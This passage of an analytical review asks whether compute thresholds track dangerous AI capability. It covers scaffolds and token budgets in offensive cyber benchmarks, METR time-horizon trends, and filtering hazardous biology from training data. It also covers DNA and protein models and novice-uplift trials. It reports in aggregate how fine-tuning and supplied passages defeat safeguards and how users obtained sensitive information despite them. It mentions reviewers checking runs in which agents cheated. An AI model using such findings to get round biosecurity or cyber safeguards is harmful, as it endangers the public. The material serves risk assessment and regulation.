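| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
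| LATS, a scaffold that explores and tests many possible solutions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |

The extra training typically used less than 1% of the original compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. This means many more people can improve a model than can train one. Under a rule based on training compute, counting the extra training would barely change a model's total, and LATS would not count at all because it adds no training.

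None of these four gains comes from a cyber test, and the models are old. Davidson and colleagues also gave no figure for many scaffolds because the model could not do the task at all without one, so there was no baseline for comparison.

More recent cyber results vary. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) considered a hypothetical attacker with eight hours on one H100, a standard AI chip, or the equivalent. With no outside help, the attacker could improve an agent's performance on a set of hacking challenges by more than 40% relative to the baseline.

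*AgentXploit* (2026) separates the effect of the scaffold from that of the budget by comparing a specialised scaffold with Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, on a benchmark of known security flaws. Codex succeeded on 38.4% of tasks with its normal budget and on 45.8% with four times as many tokens. The specialised scaffold reached 59.3%, while Codex with the same limit per task reached 46.3%. If both ran on equally capable models, the specialised scaffold added 13 points, more than the 8 points Codex gained from the extra tokens.

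General-purpose scaffolds seem to matter less. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that two companies' own coding scaffolds, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5, did no better than METR's default scaffolds, one of which is a simple loop in which the model acts and reads the result. A scaffold may add little when it only helps a model do what the model already does well, and more when it supplies a method for a particular job.

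Outside controlled comparisons, the effects of better models and better tools are hard to separate. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on its hardest private tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025, then rose to about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, better training data and changes in scaffolds and tools. Someone who saw only the scores might credit the whole rise to the new models.

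### Missing capability or a multiplier

These gains have two rival interpretations. One is that they are real increases in capability that measures of training don't capture, so effective compute leaves out a major input. An attacker cares only whether the attack works, and a model that succeeds with 50 million tokens is dangerous even if it fails with 2.5 million.

The other interpretation is that scaffolds and test-time compute multiply a model's existing ability. Given much more compute, a strong model can recover from its mistakes, while a weak one mostly repeats them. Davidson and colleagues found some support for this in 2023, when several techniques worked only on sufficiently large models. If scaffolds and extra compute don't change how the models rank, a regulator can still use a general score to decide which ones to examine first.

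At equal token budgets, newer models generally did better on AISI's hacking challenges. Across the ten models tested, the rank correlation between release date and success at 50 million tokens was 0.944, with only about one of the 45 possible pairs out of order. Newer models also tended to gain more from extra tokens, again with a correlation of 0.944, so a bigger budget tended to widen the gaps between models. However, release date is only a stand-in for general ability, and McFadyen and colleagues did not compare the cyber results with a general index.

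The multiplier varies by model. The leading models' horizon grew sevenfold at the higher token budget. If the trend at that budget is 60% steeper, the fitted lines imply that the best models of a year earlier gained very little from the extra tokens. A safety margin based on those earlier gains would have been much too small.

The effect of extra compute also depends on how it is used. On all five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among ten separate attempts helped newer models less than older ones. Long attempts may therefore widen the gap between older and newer models, while repeated short ones may narrow it. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of individual tasks, which average scores don't show.

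The order is less stable when models have equal amounts of money instead of equal numbers of tokens. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran 39 Cybench challenges three times per model, with a limit on spending for each attempt:

| Model | Limit per attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% |
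| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.75 | 43.9% |

V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, beat Opus 4.8 by 10 points at the same cost. Refusals do not explain the gap, because Opus 4.8 refused only 5 of its 117 attempts and would have scored at most 80.5% without them. V4 Flash made about 145 tool calls per challenge, compared with 24 for Opus 4.8. It also did far better than the more expensive V4 Pro at nearly the same limit. These results reflect both price and skill, and the order might be different at equal token counts. But attackers pay in money, so the ranking by cost may be the relevant one for them.

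Refusals distort other scores in the study. Claude Fable 5 scored zero because it refused every attempt, so its score reflects its safeguards and does not measure its skill.

A higher spending limit also helped V4 Flash more in attack than in defense. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 on a set of investigations into past break-ins, the model's score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

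Even if the ranking is stable, a model can cross a danger threshold when its user raises the token budget. Any exemption based on a cyber score therefore needs to specify the budget and scaffold. A limit of 2.5 million tokens is hard to justify when an attacker can buy twenty times as many for about $10. As tokens get cheaper, the realistic budget will also rise for open-weight models already released, which developers cannot recall.

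## Long autonomous tasks and training compute

A model that could complete days of work without help could run a long cyberattack or do AI research with little supervision. METR has measured this ability in models released since 2019, and it rose steadily alongside training compute until about 2024. This is the clearest case of a dangerous capability following compute, although the two have tracked each other less closely since then.

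### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.
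2. An AI agent attempts each task in six separate runs. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h, and s is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. If s is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

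The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. An agent that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes several times faster than a person. The people METR times have no previous knowledge of the project, so two hours is the time a new contractor would need, not someone who already knows the code.

### From seven months to under four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. It also suggested that the pace might have increased in 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest estimate is 3.6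 months.

Time horizons have risen accordingly. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 5 hours. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, though the 95% interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

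*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly these results overtook one careful forecast. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative.

### Why the top models are hard to measure

A logistic curve can locate the 50% point only if the suite includes enough tasks that the model fails. The best models of 2026 succeeded at most of the longest tasks in METR's suite, so their estimates depended on a handful of tasks, including some that no person had been timed on. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours with that suite are unreliable. Long tasks were already scarce in 2025, when leading models advanced through the range of one to four hours. *How to game the METR plot*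 pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range.

Adding longer tasks to the suite is slow and expensive. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, timing people on two parts of it took several researcher-years and still left gaps. Most work that takes a person more than 16 hours depends on colleagues or outside information, so it is hard to turn into a self-contained test.

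METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

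Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult tasks of each length are for AI models. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth may therefore have been easy to achieve. But the leading models had passed 30 minutes by the time o3 reached 110 minutes, so this can't explain the fast growth since.

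METR's wide intervals make it hard to check whether a general index predicts autonomy at the frontier. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) related a general capability score to METR's time horizons for 14 reasoning models and found an R² of 0.977. It predicted 16 hours for Mythos Preview before METR had tested it. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* used Anthropic's index instead and predicted about 34 hours for the version Anthropic launched. The second prediction is about twice the first, but both lie inside METR's interval for the early version.

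### What a compute slowdown would do

The number of chips that companies buy can't keep growing at recent rates forever. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would mean for autonomy. Becker works at METR. Their model starts from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. In the first equation, the horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, A improves at a rate that depends on E, the compute spent on experiments. β is positive, so ideas get harder to find as methods improve, and λ determines how much faster A improves when E increases.

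If E grows at a steady rate, the growth of A soon settles at λ/β times the growth of E. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute. The result is simple:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons both grew at roughly constant rates from 2018 to 2025, which implies that γ is constant. Halving the growth of compute would therefore halve the growth of the horizon.

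Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of several sizes trained with much the same methods. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a single slope for both families gave an R² of 0.91. R² rose to 0.95 after they corrected for models whose compute was not split efficiently between size and data. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with unchanged methods makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

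The evidence is thin, as they acknowledge. It comes from two model families, and they inferred Qwen's time horizons from ordinary benchmarks instead of running METR's tasks. The slope also seems to flatten for the largest models. Both families date from before reasoning training became widespread, so the test can't show whether γ is the same for models trained that way.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows.

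| Milestone | Predicted delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | About 2 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% success, if returns to compute diminish | About 7 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | About 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | About 7 years |

The slowdown delays harder milestones longer because more of their doublings come after it. Suppose a model now has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, and growth halves three years from now. If both horizons doubled every seven months until then, the 50% horizon would be a little over one doubling short of a working month of 167 hours, and the slowdown would delay it by about nine months. The 80% horizon would be more than three doublings short, so its delay would be about two years.

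If the model is right, a regulator who tracks research compute can forecast autonomy years ahead, and a cap on compute would slow it predictably. But the model assumes that compute alone limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve AI ever faster with the same chips. When they added human researchers to the second equation, with OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving the growth of compute slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

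That changes if AI does the research. Under the same extended equation, with compute growing three- to fourfold a year, research labour would have to grow about five- to sevenfold a year to cancel a halving of compute growth. No company could hire people that fast, but one that used AI systems as researchers might expand its research labour at that rate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as concluding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the reasoning. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR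 report*, thinks the result rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but not the version Davidson finds more plausible, in which compute becomes the limit later.

### Reinforcement learning and the faster pace

The growth since 2024 challenges the model more directly, because the model allows horizons to grow twice as fast only if compute does too. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argues that horizons grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, up from about threefold, although compute costs rose no faster than before. The essay attributes the difference largely to the rapid scaling-up of reinforcement learning.

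Like Ord, the essay's author expected this to run out as reinforcement learning took up a larger share of the compute budget. Horizons would then go back to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster pace would still leave them about ten times as long as under the old trend, a lead of about two years. A compute threshold based on the older relationship would be permanently out of date, even though autonomy and compute were again growing in step.

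We can use γ from the slowdown model to convert the speed-up into growth in effective compute. Horizons that double every seven months require effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year, which is roughly what Whitfill and colleagues get from four times as much training compute and methods 3.5 times as efficient. Horizons that double every four months require about 100-fold growth a year. If training compute still grows fourfold, methods would have to become 25 times as efficient each year. Anson Ho's interval for algorithmic progress, 2 to 50 times a year, includes that figure, so someone defending the measure could argue that autonomy still advanced in step with effective compute. But the figure of 25 was calculated to fit the observed horizons, so nobody could have used it to predict them.

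Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics. This fits the essay's account of how much reinforcement learning contributed, because both fields suit reinforcement learning. Greenblatt's observations fit it less well. Greenblatt had thought that greatly expanded reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The expansion had happened without any very large jump.

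The predicted slowdown had not come by late 2026 either. From GPT-5's level, a seven-month doubling time would have brought a 40-hour horizon around January 2028. GPT-6 Astra reached that horizon in about September 2026, well over a year earlier, although METR used a newer set of tasks. Perhaps reinforcement learning could produce more gains than the essay supposed. Something else may also have become the main cause, since OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster in early 2026 and AI systems were doing more of the research. For a regulator, these explanations differ mainly in how long they imply the fast pace will last. Whichever is right, horizons grew much faster than training compute for more than two years.

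### Levels and growth rates in different domains

METR's tasks cover the work AI companies concentrate on, so its trend might not apply elsewhere. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons on benchmarks in other fields. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. For visual computer use, where the model operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were bad at seeing what was on the screen. The trends in these fields were also roughly exponential.

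These estimates are less reliable than those for software. *BRIDGE (2026)* points out that METR had to estimate how long a person would need using rules of thumb that differed for each benchmark. But the gap for computer use is too large to be explained by such errors alone. Epoch AI gives the example of OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that took people a median of about 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of them, while the best systems at the time completed a little over 40%.

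Lyptus Research and AISI have separately measured offensive cyber skill. Lyptus adapted METR's method with the help of ten professional security experts, and AISI used its own private tasks.

| Tasks | Success rate | Example of a horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and AI research (METR) | 50% | Claude Opus 4.6: about 12 hours | 7 months from 2019, under 4 months recently |
| Offensive cyber (Lyptus) | 50% | Claude Opus 4.6: about 3 hours | 9.8 months from 2019, 5.7 months from 2024 |
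| Offensive cyber (AISI) | 80% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 16 minutes | 4.7 months from late 2024 |

Opus 4.6's measured time horizon is four times as long for software tasks as for cyber tasks, but much of this gap may come from the test conditions. Lyptus allowed only 2 million tokens per cyber task, while METR checks that its agents have enough tokens. GPT-5.3 Codex's cyber horizon more than tripled with a larger token budget.

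The growth rates for software and cyber are close when measured the same way. At the same 80% success rate and over nearly the same period, AISI's doubling times were 4.2 months for software and 4.7 for cyber. When AISI left out one model at a time, its cyber estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which includes the software figure. Lyptus's cyber doubling time is longer, at 5.7 months. But Lyptus's doubling time and METR's for software both fell by a little over 40%, as one would expect if the same change in training had sped up both skills.

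A single index can work for domains that differ only in level, because a constant lag is easy to correct for. If computer-use horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than software horizons and both double every four months, computer use lags by about two years. When growth rates differ, the correction becomes less accurate over time. For example, if software horizons double every 4.2 months and cyber horizons every 5.7, after two years cyber would be about eight or nine months further behind than the correction allowed for. With AISI's cyber estimate of 4.7 months, the error would be about three months. The two cyber estimates differ from each other by more than AISI's differs from METR's, so neither study can settle whether cyber needs its own growth rate.

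Work that requires judgement seems to differ more. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added open-ended tasks and much longer ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

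Measurements from inside companies point the same way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses capability index scores to predict METR horizons and compares them with figures from OpenAI and Google for real work by their own staff. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace. By itself, that would be another difference in level. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the index implied. That would be a difference in growth, but four months of data from one company is weak evidence.

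### Length, knowledge and skill

The time horizon may not measure autonomy at all. A task that takes a person ten hours is usually also harder than one that takes ten minutes. It may require a rarer technique, or knowledge that fewer programmers have. A longer horizon could then mean that a model knows more and reasons better, even if it is no better at working for a long time without losing track.

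Results for individual tasks support this objection. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at another third. If a task's length determined how well GPT-5 did, its results on these tasks should have been much more alike. AISI likewise found that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

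Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in human time. In this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.8, the predictions from Anthropic's index were 20 hours at 50% and 2.8 hours at 80%, so the 80% horizon was about one-seventh of the 50% horizon. Tasks of the same length that differ greatly in difficulty would produce a wide gap like this.

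Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability, adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. Many of the benchmarks in a general index depend on the same abilities, which helps explain why such an index predicts horizons so well. This overlap also makes Donahue's R² of 0.977 weaker evidence that persistence in particular follows general ability.

Time horizons depend on both persistence and expertise. Breaking into a company's network also takes both, so time horizons are a better guide to how dangerous a model is now than a test of either one alone. They are less useful for forecasting, because persistence and expertise may not improve together. If a developer found a better way for models to keep track of long projects, a model that already had the expertise could become much more dangerous while its scores on short tests hardly changed. To notice this early,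 evaluators would need tasks that differ in length but require the same knowledge and skill, and they would have to report those results separately from the overall horizon.

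## Biological knowledge and specialised biology models

A model's knowledge of biology depends on its training data as well as on how much compute was used to train it. If a developer removes hazardous biology from the data, the model can know much less about that subject than you would expect from its general score. Developers can also build a capable biological design tool by training only on DNA or proteins, with a small fraction of the compute used to train a leading chatbot.

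### Removing hazardous text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried the first approach. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from the full data. For the others, the team filtered out documents related to biological weapons in one or two stages:

1. A program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms typical of hazardous biology papers. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in.
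2. A small language model checked the remaining documents and removed those it classified as hazardous.

The stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage flagged. Even the most compute-intensive filter added less than 1% to the training compute.

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Random guessing would score 25% on both versions.

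| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, harder version | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| First stage only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The three models used the same training compute and have nearly the same general scores, but the unfiltered one scores 8 to 12 points higher on hazardous biology than the two filtered ones. They fail the equal-score test, this time because the filtered models score lower on hazardous biology than their general scores suggest. *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, found a high correlation between general ability and hazardous knowledge. That correlation therefore depends partly on developers training on similar text.

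The filtered models' ignorance was also hard to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on about 300 million tokens of hazard-related papers, and the models still resisted learning the material. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. The further training took only 17 hours on two chips, so compute was no obstacle to trying this attack. Getting good data may be harder, since WMDP's data sets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

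In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and measured the effect as lost compute. When they removed whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. Removing individual medical tokens instead increased the factor from about 30 to 7,000. The effect grew with model size, while scores in other subjects hardly changed. A single figure for effective compute can't describe the token-filtered model, because its effective compute is thousands of times lower in medicine than in other subjects.

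### What the filter did not prevent

When a passage in the prompt contained the hazardous information needed to answer a question, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well, even on questions they could not have answered from memory. A model that can search the web may therefore recover some of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model adds less in that case, because a person could run the same search.

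They also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics. It stopped the models from using the supplied passages, but no combination of defences held up when the models were both trained further and given the passages.

It is unclear how well the results would carry over to leading models. The models were small, had not been trained as chatbots and answered only factual questions. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology that the filter leaves in. By 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

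### Small models trained on DNA and proteins

Evo 2 is a model of DNA from all domains of life. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (February 2025) announced it as joint work with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities. ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, is a similar model for proteins. Both learn from biological sequences much as a language model learns from text.

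The blog post *Evo 2* gives the model's size and the amount of training data. The usual approximation, six times parameters times tokens, then gives a rough estimate of training compute. EvolutionaryScale published its own compute figure for ESM3.

| Model | Type | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | DNA | 1.0 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Proteins | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1% |
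| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | DNA | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (pretraining) | General | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| GPT-4o | General | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |

The last column uses the general reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and none of the biology models comes near it. Most of a general model's compute goes to text unrelated to biology, while all of a specialised model's compute goes to biological sequences. A capability index would also miss these models. Evo 2, for example, has no score because it can't answer questions written in English.

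The order therefore set a second threshold of 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times lower, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. This was low enough to cover ESM3 and the larger Evo 2, which used about 11 and 22 times that much compute, respectively. The smaller Evo 2 used almost exactly 10²³ FLOP, so a slightly different way of counting could change whether the rule applied. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Arc Institute announced Evo 2.

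The lower threshold, for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, would have been open to dispute. A developer who mixed in enough ordinary text could have argued that it did not apply. Some training data is already mixed. OpenAI's GPT-4b micro, a small model, was trained on protein sequences combined with information about their evolution and function.

OpenAI reports in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that protein models improved predictably with model size and training data, both of which increase training compute. A regulator could therefore use compute to compare protein models with each other, but would need a different conversion from compute to capability than for chatbots.

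The danger these models pose is less certain. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that the model predicts whether mutations are harmful, including mutations in a gene linked to breast cancer, and generates sequences as long as a small genome. Laboratory experiments confirmed that some DNA designed with it had an intended physical property, but this is far from showing that it can design a working pathogen. The developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, a precaution like the one in *Deep Ignorance*. But they released the parameters, code and data, so a skilled user could train the model further. A novice would probably get little from it, because using it requires knowing which sequence to ask for and what to do with the result.

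### General models and the Virology Capabilities Test

General models have meanwhile become very good at biology. In April 2025, Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

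The expert score looks low partly because each question lists several statements and an answer counts only if the person picks out all the true ones, so guessing rarely works. The images in many questions don't seem to be the reason, since *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used only the 107 questions in its version of the test that need no image and still reports an expert score of 21.1%.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that this general-purpose OpenAI model beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four biology knowledge tests. Refusals distort some scores, as in the cyber tests. On two of the biology tests, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions but did very well on the rest.

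### The safeguards of 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025, when they could no longer show that their models were safe without them. Anthropic acted first, with Claude Opus 4 in May. O'Brien and colleagues quote the company as saying it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had run trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with the model's help did notably better. Such trials were very small, often with only eight to ten participants.

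OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, the company treated the agent as "high capability" in biology and chemistry.

Both companies took precautions because they were unsure whether their models could help an attacker. Neither had shown that a novice could make a weapon with its model. These precautions can come too early, but waiting for proof would mean waiting for a dangerous experiment or an attack.

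### GPT-6 and protein design

Designing biological molecules is a different task from answering questions about experiments, and it used to be done by specialised models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) reports that the company's general models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code.

In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound their targets, with at least one success for each target. The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model from 2023, reported a rate of 19%. With 322 designs, a gap that large is unlikely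 to be due to chance, but the two figures come from different experiments, and differences between the targets could explain it.

GPT-6 did better at changing existing proteins, which is an easier task because the starting protein already works. When OpenAI used it to redesign the parts of small antibodies that bind to a target, 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound to the target.

On MotifBench, a computer-only test of designing proteins around a required structure, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below the specialised model RFdiffusion. A newer internal OpenAI model met the test's requirements with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. No laboratory has confirmed that advantage yet. When OpenAI described GPT-4b micro, it warned that computer-only tests of protein models are often of limited value.

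General models now outperform most human experts on virology questions, but in protein design they only roughly match RFdiffusion, a three-year-old specialised model, and the laboratory result still depended on specialised tools. Beating RFdiffusion would not show that general models are ahead of the best specialised models of 2026.

For a regulator, it may matter more that general models can now operate the specialised ones. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol excelled at running protein-design workflows and reproducing published biological AI tools. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview have run whole design projects with open-source protein models, without human decisions along the way, and produced binding proteins for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. A specialised model that is little use to a novice today could therefore become more dangerous when someone releases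 a better general model, even if the specialised model's parameters and training compute stay the same. A compute threshold applied to each model separately cannot account for this increase in danger.

### From test scores to real help

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models help novices solve computer-based biology problems of a kind that could be misused. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, the assisted novices beat the experts. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so participants were not getting everything the models could offer. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting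 sensitive information despite the safeguards.

A laboratory trial gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked unsupervised on harmless tasks that resemble the steps in producing a virus. The models ran without safety classifiers.

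| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only nine people in total finished the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, but it makes a gain as large as the fourfold one at the computer unlikely. The group with language models also got further through most individual steps.

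One explanation is that the participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn only by doing. The other is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for evidence in the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on one task that begins with planning a person can do entirely at a computer.

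Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 participants who reached that stage as having planned correctly. Since only 12 succeeded, most of the failures seemed to come from poor laboratory skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the notebooks that only 29 had used a workable plan, which raises the success rate at the practical stage from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). If all 60 had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who plan carefully may also work more carefully.

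The models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found, and they cope better with badly written questions, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The earlier trial partly supports this claim. More than half of the novices with only the internet learned to grow cells, but very few in either group completed the whole sequence.

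The 2025 trial is good evidence that VCT scores overstated the practical help models could give at the time, but much weaker evidence about current models. The lag between models' knowledge and the practical help they give may be shrinking, but measuring it in months would require repeating the experiment with newer models.

Both studies also tested novices, but trained scientists are a concern too. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development. Trained scientists already have the laboratory skills that novices lack, so they may benefit more from help with research and design. According to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI now tests for such help by checking whether a model can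 predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments, invent new computational methods and run much of a simulated laboratory workflow. These tests come closer than the VCT to what an expert would want from a model, but they measure the model alone. A trial with experts would be needed to find out how much more they achieve with the model's help.

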